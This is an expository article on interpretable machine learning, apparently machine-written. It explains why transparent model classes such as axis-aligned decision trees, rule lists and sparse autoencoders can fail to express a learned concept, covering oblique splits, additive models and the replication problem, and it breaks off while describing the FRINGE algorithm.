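# When a Transparent Model Class Cannot Express the Concept It Has Learned

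## What makes a model transparent, and how a concept can fail to fit it

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns a description of a case into a prediction, and a learning algorithm chooses the function by fitting it to examples. Many current models, especially large neural networks, contain so many interacting numbers that nobody can tell from reading them how they arrive at an output. One of the oldest ways to address this is to restrict the form of the model. A transparent model class is a family of models that people are said to understand by reading them. Examples include lists of if-then rules, the sparse dictionaries that researchers fit to the inside of a neural network, and small decision trees, which are branching series of yes/no tests that fit on a page.

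Each form can express some concepts briefly and others only at great length or in fragments. A model restricted to one form can therefore predict a concept accurately even though a reader could not recognize that concept anywhere in it.

### Following the whole model and reading its parts

"Understanding a model" has more than one meaning. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the prediction in reasonable time. A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own, as when a node of a tree picks out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. (Lipton's third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure rather than the finished model.)

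A model can have either property without the other. A balanced tree with twelve levels of tests has 4,096 leaves. Each test may be easy to understand, and anyone can check a single prediction in twelve steps, but nobody can keep the whole tree in mind. A formula with four weights on anonymised inputs is easy to compute by hand, but its parts mean nothing to the person computing it. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule systems and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the distinction and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

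Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, made the case for using such models wherever the stakes are high. They define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, specific to its domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. For trees, a typical way to impose the constraint is to minimise

$$\text{average prediction error} + C \times \text{number of leaves},$$

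where the constant C sets how much accuracy a leaf must buy. Their main practical argument is troubleshooting. COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, could require over 130 variables, and typing errors in them affect people's sentences. It seems to be no more accurate than a very sparse tree on a couple of variables. Rudin and colleagues find no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They do grant that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, particularly in extremely small models, and that concession is where the trouble with awkward concepts comes in.

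Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, calls the interpretability of decision trees a misconception, because the path from root to leaf can contain any amount of redundancy. Suppose the concept is "at least one of ten alarms is on" and the tree tests the alarms in order. When only the tenth alarm is on, the path contains ten conditions, nine of them "off", although the tenth alone settles the answer. Removing such redundancy is not always easy. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, showed that some kinds of explanation take a prohibitive amount of computation to generate, even when the whole tree or rule list is open to inspection. The alarm tree is still readable as a whole, but these results weaken the case for offering a single path as the reason for a decision.

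### The native forms

The native form of a model class is the set of basic pieces it is built from and the ways it may combine them. A concept is the distinction or quantity that the model has to capture, described independently of any model class. For example, "odd number" is a concept whether or not a given model has a term for it. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a human concept as a set of inputs, fixed before anyone looks at the model.

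Trees and rules test attributes, the input variables that describe a case. In the most common kind of decision tree, every test is an axis-aligned split, which compares one attribute with a threshold, such as "income above 30,000". An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several attributes with a threshold, such as "income minus twice the debt above 10,000". Murthy, Kasif and Salzberg point out in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees* that an axis-aligned split is an oblique split with every weight but one set to zero, and that a tree limited to axis-aligned splits has to approximate a slanting boundary with a staircase.

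A rule list, or decision list, is an ordered series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the output. For example, if the applicant has defaulted before, refuse; otherwise, if the applicant owns a home, accept; otherwise, refuse. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, describes the form as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first. The meaning of each rule depends on the rules before it. Read alone, "homeowners are accepted" is false, because the first rule refuses homeowners who have defaulted.

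Unlike a rule list, a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) is unordered. It is an "or" of terms, each of which is an "and" of simple conditions, such as "(red and heavy) or (edible and not red)". Trees, rule lists and DNFs can be converted into each other. For example, each path through a tree to a leaf can serve as a rule in a list, and the paths that end in "yes" make up a DNF. However, the same concept can take longer to write in one form than in another.

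Neural networks are not built from readable pieces like these. For each input, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is something the network represents in these activations. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept as one direction in activation space and adds these directions together. On this view, the activations for a Hebrew sentence about a bridge might be roughly four steps along a "bridge" direction plus two along a "Hebrew" direction.

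A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover such directions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, write its two steps as

$$z = g(W^{\top}x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_d.$$

Here x is the vector of activations. The encoder, with weights W and offsets b_e, turns it into a list z of latent values. A latent is one unit of the SAE, and its direction is one column of the dictionary D. The function g is often a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, adds the results and a constant b_d, and so produces the reconstruction x̂. In the basic version, training minimises

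$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which drives most latents to zero. With a ReLU, the latents are never negative, so the penalty is their sum multiplied by a chosen constant λ. For the bridge sentence, with latents at 4 and 2 and all others at zero, the penalty is 6λ. A dictionary usually has more latents than the activations have dimensions, but only a few are active on any one input, and a person can try to name each of those from the inputs that activate it. Hindupur and colleagues cite latents in language models that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge and to Hebrew script.

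An SAE is therefore meant to have readable parts. Nobody simulates a dictionary of a million latents, but a person can both read the parts of a small tree and simulate the whole.

### Language bias

The idea that a learner's vocabulary limits what it can learn is usually called language bias, and it is much older than sparse autoencoders. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) studied learners whose bias comes entirely from the language used to describe concepts. They warned that with the wrong language a concept "may be impossible to describe (and therefore to learn)".

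Utgoff and Mitchell take their example from calculus. One method of integration works on odd powers of the cosine, and a program has to learn when to use it. The program's language has terms for "integer" and "real number" but none for "odd integer". Given the fifth and seventh powers as successes and one other power as a failure, the program can find no description that fits all three. One repair is to add the term "5 or 7", which fits the examples but leaves out the ninth power, where the method also works. Another is to work backwards through the solution to see why the method succeeded. This yields the condition that (c − 1)/2 must be an integer, where c is the power, which is the definition of an odd integer. Utgoff and Mitchell prefer this condition because it is more general, and add that combining existing terms with "and", "or" and "not" is unlikely ever to produce it.

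Gordon and DesJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, later divided this kind of bias into a language, an implementation of that language (such as rules or trees) and a set of primitive terms. Together, these are close to what native form means here. They call the bias correct if the hypotheses it allows include the target concept. This test is useful but coarse, because a bias can pass it even when the only correct hypothesis is ten thousand lines long.

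### Inexpressible, too long, or scattered

A concept can fit a model class badly in three ways. It is inexpressible if no model in the class represents it at any size. It is too long if an exact model exists but is too large for anyone to read. It is scattered if the model reproduces the right behaviour but no single part of the model represents the concept.

The concept "odd number" can fail to fit in either of the first two ways, depending on the range of numbers. A decision tree that can only compare the number with thresholds cannot express the concept over all whole numbers, because a finite tree has a highest threshold and gives every number above it the same answer. Over the numbers 1 to 20, an exact tree exists, with nineteen thresholds and one leaf for each number. Over 1 to 1,000, it needs a thousand leaves. If the remainder after division by two is added as an attribute, a single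 test is enough in every case.

Blockeel notes in *Hypothesis space* that when every attribute is either true or false, trees and rule sets can represent any function of the attributes. A concept can then be inexpressible either because the vocabulary lacks a needed attribute or because someone has capped the size of the model. Gordon and DesJardins give an example of the first, in which a learner has to predict which blocks will stay put on a table. The answer depends on shape, so a language with words only for size and colour cannot state it. As an example of the second, if each DNF term may hold at most four conditions, no formula can express "all five symptoms are present", because a term with four of them also covers patients who lack the fifth. Capping depth, the standard way to keep a tree simulatable, has the same effect, and a tree too shallow for the concept will misclassify some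 cases.

Without a cap, the length of a DNF formula can grow quickly, as it does for the concept "an odd number of these k switches is on". A term that leaves out any switch covers cases of both kinds, since flipping that switch changes the answer. So every term must mention all k switches and picks out exactly one case, and the formula needs 2^(k−1) terms. For ten switches, that is 512 terms of ten conditions each.

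A tree can also be long because the algorithm searched poorly, and one has to rule this out before concluding that the model class doesn't suit the concept. Standard algorithms choose one split at a time and never go back to fix a bad one. Rudin and colleagues show a 16-leaf tree from CART, a classic algorithm of this type, that classified 69.44% of the test cases correctly on a benchmark called Monk 2. GOSDT, which searches for the best balance of accuracy and sparsity, produced a 9-leaf tree that classified 73.15% correctly.

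Scattering can occur even in a small model. For two switches, a decision tree needs three tests to express the concept "exactly one is on", with the first switch tested at the top and the second tested once in each branch. Anyone can simulate this tree, but no single node represents "the switches differ", so a reader has to reconstruct that meaning from how the tests are arranged.

This is the usual failure in sparse autoencoders, and Zhang and colleagues work out when it arises for ReLU latents. Each such latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. The region where several chosen latents are all active is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If a flat boundary can separate a concept's cluster of points from all other inputs, one latent is enough. If other inputs surround the cluster, several latents can enclose it together, but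 none of them alone marks the concept. If the concept is instead a ring with other inputs in the middle, no finite set of jointly active latents can pick it out, because any convex region that contains the ring also contains the middle. Separate latents could each cover an arc of the ring, but no single latent would then represent the whole ring. These results are about which descriptions exist when the encoder's weights can take any values, and training may well fail to find them.

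### Why accuracy does not reveal the problem

A model can learn a concept it cannot express, because "learn" in this field usually means to predict correctly on new cases from the same source as the training data. The twenty-leaf tree for odd numbers is always right on numbers from 1 to 20, but it answers "even" for every larger number and is wrong half the time. On a test set drawn from 1 to 20, it gives the same answers as a tree that tests the remainder after division by 2.

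Rivest notes that an algorithm that has seen every possible combination of attribute values knows the complete truth table. In this extreme case its predictions are perfect, but all it has is a table. Real models fall between the table and the concept, and they approximate the concept with the pieces their native form supplies. More data and more pieces improve the approximation, so the score rises while the model gets harder to read. The signs of a misfit are instead a size that keeps growing as the range of cases widens, the same test recurring in different branches, or errors just outside the range of the training data.

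### Transparent models and transparent descriptions

When a decision tree makes the decisions itself, a reader can see the actual decision procedure. If the tree fits the concept poorly, that procedure is at worst long or somewhat inaccurate. An SAE's dictionary is a description fitted afterwards to a network that computes in its own way, so a poor fit can also make the description false.

Rudin and colleagues insist on this distinction between interpretable models and approximations of opaque ones, and they use COMPAS as a cautionary example. The news organisation ProPublica examined an approximation of the secret COMPAS score, found that race was an important variable in it, and concluded that COMPAS itself depends on race other than through age and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues call that inference faulty because a variable can be important in an approximation without being important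 in the original model. They add that it remains unclear how COMPAS does depend on race.

A dictionary of directions carries the same risk. *Projecting Assumptions* shows that each SAE design assumes something about how concepts lie in activation space, and that changing the design can reveal new concepts or hide old ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that SAEs in practice split curved structures among many local, partly redundant latents. Someone who takes such a dictionary at face value would conclude that the network contains many small, separate features when it actually contains one connected structure.

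A low reconstruction error does not rule this out. A dictionary with one direction for each recorded activation vector could reconstruct every vector exactly, using a single active entry each time, but it would describe only the recorded vectors and nothing the network does with them.

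## Weighted sums in trees that test one attribute at a time

Many quantities that people use to make decisions combine several measurements. A lender compares income with debt, and a doctor divides a patient's weight by the square of their height. A tree limited to axis-aligned splits cannot test such a combination directly, so it has to approximate it with many single-attribute tests, sometimes a very large number.

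### The diagonal of a square

Take two attributes, x and y, with cases spread evenly over a square whose sides have length 1. The concept is "y is greater than x", so the boundary between yes and no is the square's diagonal. An axis-aligned tree can approximate it by cutting the square into m vertical strips of equal width and testing y once in each strip, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. The result is a staircase with 2m leaves. In each strip the tree misclassifies two small triangles, one on either side of the middle. Each triangle has two sides of length 1/(2m) and an area of 1/(8m²), so the total error is

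$$2m \times \frac{1}{8m^2} = \frac{1}{4m}.$$

A tree therefore needs 25 strips and 50 leaves to reach an error of 1%, and 500 leaves to reach 0.1%. A tree with a single oblique split, "y minus x is above 0", has two leaves and makes no errors.

No axis-aligned tree of the same size has a lower error than the strips. Every leaf is a rectangle, so if the diagonal runs through a leaf over a horizontal distance d, the leaf contains the d-by-d square around that piece of the diagonal, with half of the square on each side. The leaf assigns one class to all its points, so it misclassifies at least one of these halves, an area of d²/2. The distances add up to 1, and the total error is smallest when all the leaves share the diagonal equally. With L leaves, the error is therefore at least 1/(2L), which the strips achieve.

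Anyone can follow the 50-leaf tree for a single case. If the tests on x keep halving the range, a prediction takes at most six tests. Reading the concept off the tree is much harder. A typical leaf predicts yes for cases with x between 0.36 and 0.40 and y above 0.38. No leaf compares x with y. If the concept were "y is greater than the square of x", the leaf would have the same form, with a threshold of about 0.14. The two trees differ in how the 25 thresholds on y change from strip to strip. A reader would have to collect these thresholds from 25 branches and plot them to see a straight line.

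The staircase also has no steps beyond the range of the data. For x = 1.5 and y = 1.2, the tree applies the threshold of its last strip, 0.98, and wrongly outputs yes.

For a concept such as "the sum of these three attributes is above 1.5", the boundary is a surface that the tree has to cover with small boxes, so halving the error takes about four times as many leaves. With k attributes it takes about 2^(k−1) times as many, while one oblique split is still enough.

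### Searching for an oblique split

An oblique split is only useful if an algorithm can find it. Murthy and colleagues count the possibilities. With n cases and d attributes, there are n × d different axis-aligned splits, but there can be as many as

$$2^d \binom{n}{d}$$

oblique ones. For 100 cases and ten attributes, that is 1,000 against nearly 18 quadrillion. A program can easily try all the axis-aligned splits and keep the best. Finding the oblique split that misclassifies the fewest cases is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case.

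Their system, OC1 (1994), searches by small improvements. At each node it starts from the best axis-aligned split and changes one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. This reduces the search to one dimension. With two attributes, the test has the form ax + by + c > 0. If x is positive, a case passes the test exactly when

$$a > -\frac{by + c}{x}.$$

Each case therefore has one critical value of a. OC1 sorts these values, tries a point between each pair of neighbours and keeps the point that best separates the classes. It then moves to the next weight and continues until changing any single weight no longer helps.

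At that point, changing several weights at once may still give a better split. OC1 therefore also tries jumps in random directions, and it repeats the whole search from random starting splits, 20 times per node by default. OC1 uses the best axis-aligned split if no oblique split beats it.

Murthy and colleagues tested OC1's search on artificial data with known concepts, comparing only oblique methods. In one dataset of 2,000 cases and ten attributes, the concept was "the first five attributes add up to less than the last five", which a single oblique split expresses exactly. Without random steps, OC1's trees averaged 67 leaves and 89.8% accuracy. With 20 restarts and up to 20 random jumps at a time, they averaged 13.9 leaves and 97.2% accuracy. OC1 consistently found the single split only when allowed 200 jumps. LMDT, an older system that trains a linear classifier at each node, averaged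 2.2 leaves and 99.7% accuracy. On a tilted chequerboard, however, LMDT produced 70 leaves, while OC1 with random steps came close to the minimum of eight.

A reader of the 67-leaf tree for the ten-attribute concept would find 66 splits, many with different weights, and could reasonably conclude that the concept was complicated.

### Fewer leaves, longer tests

On six real datasets, Murthy and colleagues did compare OC1 with axis-aligned trees, using a version of OC1 restricted to axis-aligned splits and two standard algorithms, CART and C4.5. Laack (2025), in *CART-ELC*, later ran a new algorithm of that name on the same datasets. It searches exhaustively through a limited set of oblique splits, and Laack allowed at most two attributes per split (up to four for the irises). Each cell below gives the accuracy in percent, followed by the average number of leaves.

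| Dataset | OC1 | OC1, axis-aligned only | CART | C4.5 | CART-ELC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars and galaxies, bright | 98.9 / 4.3 | 98.1 / 6.9 | 98.5 / 13.9 | 98.5 / 14.3 | 98.9 / 3.7 |
| Stars and galaxies, dim | 95.0 / 13.0 | 94.0 / 29.3 | 94.2 / 30.4 | 93.3 / 77.9 | 95.2 / 9.8 |
| Breast cancer | 96.2 / 2.8 | 94.5 / 6.4 | 95.0 / 11.5 | 95.3 / 9.8 | 96.3 / 2.0 |
| Irises | 94.7 / 3.1 | 92.7 / 3.2 | 93.8 / 4.3 | 95.1 / 4.6 | 95.1 / 4.8 |
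| Boston housing | 82.4 / 6.9 | 81.8 / 8.6 | 82.1 / 15.1 | 83.2 / 28.2 | 83.5 / 4.0 |
| Diabetes | 74.4 / 5.4 | 73.8 / 11.4 | 73.9 / 11.5 | 71.4 / 56.3 | 74.5 / 4.0 |

The two versions of OC1 differ only in the kind of split, so they give the cleanest comparison. Oblique splits raise accuracy by 0.6 to 2 percentage points. They cut the number of leaves by more than half on three datasets, but hardly at all on the iris dataset. Laack's trees are smaller than OC1's oblique trees on five of the six datasets, at about the same accuracy. Laack's figures are slightly too favorable, because he chose each tree's depth and the number of attributes per split using the same cross-validation scores that the table reports.

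Murthy and colleagues note in a footnote that an oblique tree with fewer leaves may still contain more information, because each of its tests is more complex. This difference can be large for the dim stars and galaxies, which have 14 attributes. An axis-aligned test consists of an attribute and a threshold, so the 29-leaf tree contains about 57 items. A full oblique test has 14 weights and a constant, so OC1's 13-leaf tree can contain up to 180. A test on two attributes has two names, two weights and a threshold, so the CART-ELC tree contains at most about 44. By this count, the full oblique tree can be the longest of the three, and only the tree restricted to two attributes per test has both fewer leaves and fewer items than the axis-aligned tree.

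Oblique splits help less when no weighted sum fits the concept well. *Using Oblique Decision Trees for the Morphological Classification of Galaxies* (Owens, Griffiths and Ratnatunga, 1996) used OC1 to sort 5,217 galaxies into five types from 13 measurements. With only axis-aligned splits, OC1 built a tree with 43 leaves and 63% accuracy. The best of five oblique trees had 23 leaves and the same accuracy, but the five averaged only 61%. Another oblique tree, built with a different measure of split quality, had six leaves and reached 62%. An earlier neural network had reached only 64.1%, and Owens and colleagues suspect that the human labels contain errors or that the measurements carry too little information.

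OC1 fixes each split before it moves on to the next. Newer algorithms adjust all the splits of a tree together and produce much more accurate oblique trees. In *Can a Single Tree Outperform an Entire Forest?*, Mao and Cao (2024) tested one such method, GET, on 16 regression datasets. Its average R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the predictions account for, was 81.77%, against 74.18% for CART and 81.94% for random forests, which average the predictions of hundreds of trees. However, the GET trees had 477 leaves on average and about 7,100 numbers in their splits. Mao and Cao consider them more interpretable than the alternatives because each model is a single tree and is shallower than CART's, but nobody could read a model of that size as a whole.

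Mao and Cao's results for small trees are stronger evidence for oblique splits. When they limited every tree to two levels of tests, GET reached 70.24% and CART 46.45%. With eight levels, CART reached only 69.07%. The two-level GET tree has three splits and, since none of the datasets has more than 40 attributes, at most 123 numbers. An eight-level CART tree can have 255 tests, or 510 items, so the oblique tree is shorter even if one counts every weight. However, GET takes thousands of times longer to train than CART.

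The most recent of these methods, from *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026), represents the tree as an equivalent neural network, in which each trainable weight corresponds to exactly one weight in the tree. This avoids a problem with many earlier algorithms, which replaced each yes/no test with a probability during training and lost accuracy when they converted it back. The method's classification trees were more accurate than those of the four competing methods, including CART, on every dataset tested. In regression, its trees beat those of TAO, a leading oblique method, on 80% of the datasets, by 3% on average.

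The datasets ranged up to the MNIST handwritten digits, which have 780 attributes. A split on a weighted sum of 780 pixels has the same form as a single unit in a neural network, and putting it in a tree does not make it easier to read.

### Sums of separate effects

Trees have a related problem in regression, where each leaf predicts a number, usually the average outcome of the training cases that fall into it. Suppose that the price of a house is an amount for its floor area, plus an amount for its age, plus an amount for its distance from the station. Statisticians call this an additive model:

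$$f(x) = \phi_1(x_1) + \phi_2(x_2) + \dots + \phi_s(x_s).$$

Each φ is a curve showing the effect of one attribute, and s is the number of attributes that matter. The concept is easy to describe because it consists of s separate curves. But a tree that splits on floor area first has to learn the effect of age again in every branch. Either-or concepts also cause this repetition.

Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, worked out what this repetition costs. They start by dividing a tree's expected squared error into two parts. For a tree with L leaves and n training cases, the error is at least

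$$\sum_{\text{leaves } C} P(C)\,\mathrm{Var}(f \mid C) \;+\; \frac{L\sigma^2}{2n}.$$

The first part, the bias, measures how much the true value f varies among the cases that share a leaf, weighted by the probability P(C) that a case falls there. It would remain even with unlimited data. The second part, the variance, arises because each leaf estimates its average from a limited number of noisy cases (σ² is the variance of the noise). Adding leaves lowers the bias but raises the variance, because each average is then based on fewer cases.

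To find the best compromise, Tan and colleagues treat the leaves as a lossy code, a compressed description that discards detail. The tree replaces all the attributes of a case with a leaf number and predicts from that number alone. Information theory gives the number of code words needed to keep the loss below a given level. Because every relevant attribute affects the outcome, the code has to record each one with some precision, so each additional attribute multiplies the number of leaves needed.

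A simplified version of the calculation shows where their result comes from. Let the effects be straight lines and let the leaves be boxes with sides of length δ along the s relevant attributes. The bias is then proportional to δ². It takes δ^(−s) boxes to fill the space, so the variance is proportional to δ^(−s)/n. The best δ makes the two parts about equal, which gives an error of order

$$n^{-2/(s+2)}.$$

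Tan and colleagues proved that no tree of the kind they study can improve on this rate, even if someone chooses the leaves with full knowledge of the true function. The weakness therefore comes from predicting with a separate average in each leaf, not from choosing splits greedily, one at a time. Each average uses only the data in its own leaf, even though other leaves contain information about the same effect.

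With ten relevant attributes, the tree's error shrinks as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much data. Methods designed for additive models can achieve n^(−2/3), where halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much. With 20 relevant attributes, the tree needs 2,048 times as much data, while the additive method still needs about 2.8 times as much. The best number of leaves is of order n^(s/(s+2)), where s is the number of relevant attributes. For ten attributes and 10,000 cases, that is roughly 2,000 leaves, ignoring constant factors. A tree small enough to read would have far fewer leaves and therefore a large bias.

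The theorem assumes that splits are axis-aligned and that each leaf predicts the average of its cases. It also assumes that the trees are "honest", meaning that one sample determines the leaves and a separate sample determines the averages. The attributes must vary continuously, and each relevant one must have a smooth effect that keeps rising or keeps falling over at least one interval. The result differs for yes/no attributes, because a finite tree with up to 2^s leaves can represent the function exactly.

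Standard CART isn't honest, so Tan and colleagues also ran simulations with 50 attributes, of which 10 or 20 mattered. The error of honest CART fell almost as fast as the theorem allows. Standard CART had a larger error that fell at a similar rate. However, honest CART had twice as much data, since it received a second sample of the same size for its averages. The error of random forests fell markedly faster than either, but still more slowly than additive methods can achieve.

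### Changing the tree to fit the sum

If all the effects are straight lines, oblique splits also solve this problem, because the tree can cut the space into parallel slices along the weighted sum. With L slices, the bias is proportional to 1/L² and the variance to L/n, so the best L is of order n^(1/3) and the error is of order n^(−2/3), the additive rate. For 10,000 cases that means about 20 leaves instead of 2,000, again ignoring constants. All the splits would use the same weights with different thresholds, so a person could read the tree as one formula followed by a table of steps.

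When effects are curved, no single weighted sum puts the cases in the right order, so the tree needs several. Cattaneo, Chandak and Klusowski (2023), in *Convergence Rates of Oblique Regression Trees for Flexible Function Libraries*, studied functions that are sums of curves, each applied to a different weighted sum of the attributes. This family includes additive models and neural networks with one hidden layer. They proved that oblique regression trees can be about as accurate as neural networks on such functions under certain conditions, including one on how likely the search is to find a nearly optimal split. They suggest that a model can be accurate without being less interpretable, which holds if any tree counts as interpretable. But a tree that matches a neural network may need as many weighted sums as the network does.

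Another approach is to keep the axis-aligned tests and add up the outputs of several small trees. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (2022) describes FIGS, which at each step can either split a leaf of an existing tree or start a new tree. The prediction is the sum of one leaf value from each tree. This suits additive concepts because each tree can represent one effect. If ten attributes each have an effect with four steps, a single tree needs 4^10 leaves, or more than a million, to represent every combination, while ten separate trees need four leaves each, or 40 in total.

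Summing trees doesn't reduce the number of leaves needed for the diagonal. One tree's score can rise with y in equal steps while another's falls with x in equal steps, and the answer is "yes" when the total is above zero. These two trees have 51 leaves between them and give the same answers as the single tree with 50, but they are easier to read because they show the effects of y and x separately.

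The drawback is that a reader can no longer explain a prediction by following a single path. They have to find the right leaf in every tree and add the values, as with a medical points score. A leaf's value in an ordinary regression tree is the average outcome of its cases, whereas in FIGS it is a contribution to a total and depends on the other trees. An optional final step goes through the finished trees several times and refits each tree's leaf values to reduce the error of the whole sum.

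Tan and colleagues suggest hierarchical shrinkage as a remedy for the isolation of the leaves. This method keeps the splits but pulls each leaf's prediction towards the averages of the larger groups above it in the tree. The tree stays as long as before, so shrinkage can reduce noise but doesn't make the concept easier to see. It may not reduce errors much either. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, compared tree methods on 26 classification datasets and found an average accuracy of 85.1% with hierarchical shrinkage and 85.2% with plain CART. But these trees had at most about six levels, and a shallow tree has many cases per leaf and little noise to remove. The comparison also left out regression, where Tan and colleagues located the problem.

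Upadhya and Cohen themselves propose putting a curve at each node. An ordinary test sends low values of an attribute one way and high values the other. A node in their shape-function trees can send any set of intervals to the left and the rest to the right, so one test could separate normal body temperatures from both fever and hypothermia. To build a node, their algorithm first fits a small tree to one attribute to cut the attribute's range into intervals. It then assigns the intervals to branches, switching one at a time as long as this separates the classes better. In their introductory example, two such nodes replace six ordinary splits. On the 26 datasets, the trees averaged 86.3%, and 87.8% when a node could have three branches.

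They also prove that the saving in nodes has no upper limit. The proof uses functions of one attribute that alternate between two classes, much as whole numbers alternate between odd and even. A shape-function tree handles any number of alternations with a fixed number of nodes, but the curve inside the node then has one segment for each alternation. A count of nodes leaves out this added complexity in the curve. It may still be a good trade, since people can spot a regular pattern in a picture more easily than in a hundred branches.

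A curve over one attribute still can't compare two attributes, so no finite tree built from these curves can represent the diagonal exactly. Upadhya and Cohen therefore also allow curves over pairs of attributes, which a reader can inspect as a coloured map. On 23 of the datasets, these trees averaged 91.4%, against 89.6% for BiCART, which uses straight oblique splits on two attributes. On two of the datasets, two levels of maps did about as well as six levels of straight two-attribute splits.

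### When a weighted sum is readable

Whether an oblique split helps a reader depends partly on whether its weighted sum means anything. In *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*, Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2026) give an example where it does. They predicted diabetes from a US health survey with a small set of if-then rules, each of which adds a number to a score. When they allowed weighted sums of the logarithms of the attributes, the rules could use the body mass index, which is weight divided by height squared, because its logarithm is log(weight) − 2 log(height). The new model contained this quantity, which any doctor would recognise, and was simpler than a model with ordinary thresholds and about equally accurate.

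Bridge engineers similarly summarise the condition of a bridge's parts in a weighted index and make repairs when the index crosses a threshold. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) points out that an oblique split has nearly the same form, since it also compares a weighted sum with a threshold.

Most weighted sums have no such name. For the iris data, Behzadimanesh and colleagues obtained a single rule that recognises the versicolor species. One of its three conditions is that 0.86 times the petal length minus the sepal width is at least −0.5. They measure complexity by adding up the rules, the conditions and the attributes used in each condition. This rule scores 8, while the four ordinary rules they show for comparison, with eight conditions in total, score 20. Across 14 prediction tasks, their method produced simpler models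 by this measure than the alternatives, with similar or better accuracy.

But they acknowledge that the measure mainly reflects how much storage a model needs rather than how hard it is to work through, and that it doesn't account for how much harder mental arithmetic is than comparing a number with a threshold. For example, it counts the petal length once in both conditions, even though a reader can see at a glance whether a petal is at most 5.2 centimetres long but has to multiply and subtract to check the weighted condition.

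The weights can also mislead when two attributes nearly always agree. If applicants' incomes this year and last year are nearly always similar, then three times this year's income minus twice last year's behaves almost like either income alone. A reader who took the weights at face value would conclude that a high income last year counts against the applicant.

Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, argues for keeping axis-aligned splits. Tabular data often mixes very different kinds of attributes, each with its own direct relationship to the outcome. Marton's example is a tree for credit applications, which tests in turn whether the customer already has a loan, whether the balance is above a threshold and whether the customer is over 26. A weighted sum of these attributes would mean little to a loan officer. If the concept consists of separate thresholds, an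 axis-aligned tree is shorter and clearer than one that splits on weighted sums.

There appears to be no study in which people read oblique trees. Upadhya and Cohen cite evidence that people find classification trees with longer paths and more leaves harder to understand. They also call oblique trees hard to interpret on most datasets because each split involves so many attributes, and Laack makes the same criticism. Neither point is enough to tell whether a reader would find three splits of ten weights each easier to understand than 50 leaves of simple thresholds. Upadhya and Cohen concede that the curves in their own trees may take more effort to understand than thresholds, and they leave tests with human readers to future work.

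## Either-or concepts in decision trees

A concept can be awkward for a decision tree even when it involves no arithmetic and every attribute is either on or off. An example is "x1 and x2, or x3 and x4 and x5". A bank might use such a concept to accept applicants who either have a job and savings, or own a house, have a guarantor and have no other debts. The concept's disjunctive normal form (DNF) has two terms and five conditions in total. A rule list needs one rule for each term and a default answer of "no".

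### Copies of the same test

The smallest tree for this concept tests x1 first and then, if x1 is on, x2. If both are on, the answer is yes. Otherwise the tree still has to check x3, x4 and x5. This happens when x1 is off, or when x1 is on and x2 is off, and these two cases lie on different branches. The branches of a tree never rejoin, so each needs its own copy of the three remaining tests. The tree therefore has 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 tests for a concept with five conditions.

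Pagallo, in *Learning DNF by Decision Trees*, named this the replication problem in 1989. It gets worse quickly as the number of terms grows. Suppose a concept has k terms of two attributes each, with no attribute in common. The tree tests one pair at the top and then needs a complete tree for the other k − 1 pairs in two places. The number of tests is therefore N(k) = 2 + 2N(k − 1), which works out to

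$$N(k) = 2(2^k - 1).$$

With five pairs, the tree has 62 tests and the DNF has ten conditions, and with ten pairs the counts are 2,046 and 20. Some of the copies disappear when terms share attributes, but according to Pagallo the pattern is still common.

In the tree with 62 tests, the check on the last pair appears in 16 places, and a reader has to compare them to see that they are the same. The copies also make the concept harder to learn, because the algorithm has to discover each one from its own small share of the data. If all combinations of values are equally common, only one case in 1,024 reaches the yes leaf at the end of the longest path, so a training set of 1,000 cases contains about one such case. With so little data, the algorithm may choose a wrong test or stop too early. The tree then treats some cases differently even though the concept does not distinguish between them.

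### FRINGE

If a single test checked whether x1 and x2 are both on, all the examples that failed it would go down one branch instead of two, and the tree would need only four tests. A second combined test, for x3, x4 and x5, would reduce that to two. Choosing which combinations to offer is hard, because twenty on/off attributes allow 760 combinations of two conditions and 9,120 of three, and most of them are useless.

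Pagallo's algorithm, FRINGE, takes its combinations from the tree itself. It grows an ordinary tree and prunes it using held-out examples. For each yes leaf, it then joins the last two tests on the path with "and" to make a new on/off attribute. It adds these attributes to the original ones, describes the training cases again with the larger set and grows a new tree. It repeats this until no new attributes turn up or their number reaches a limit.

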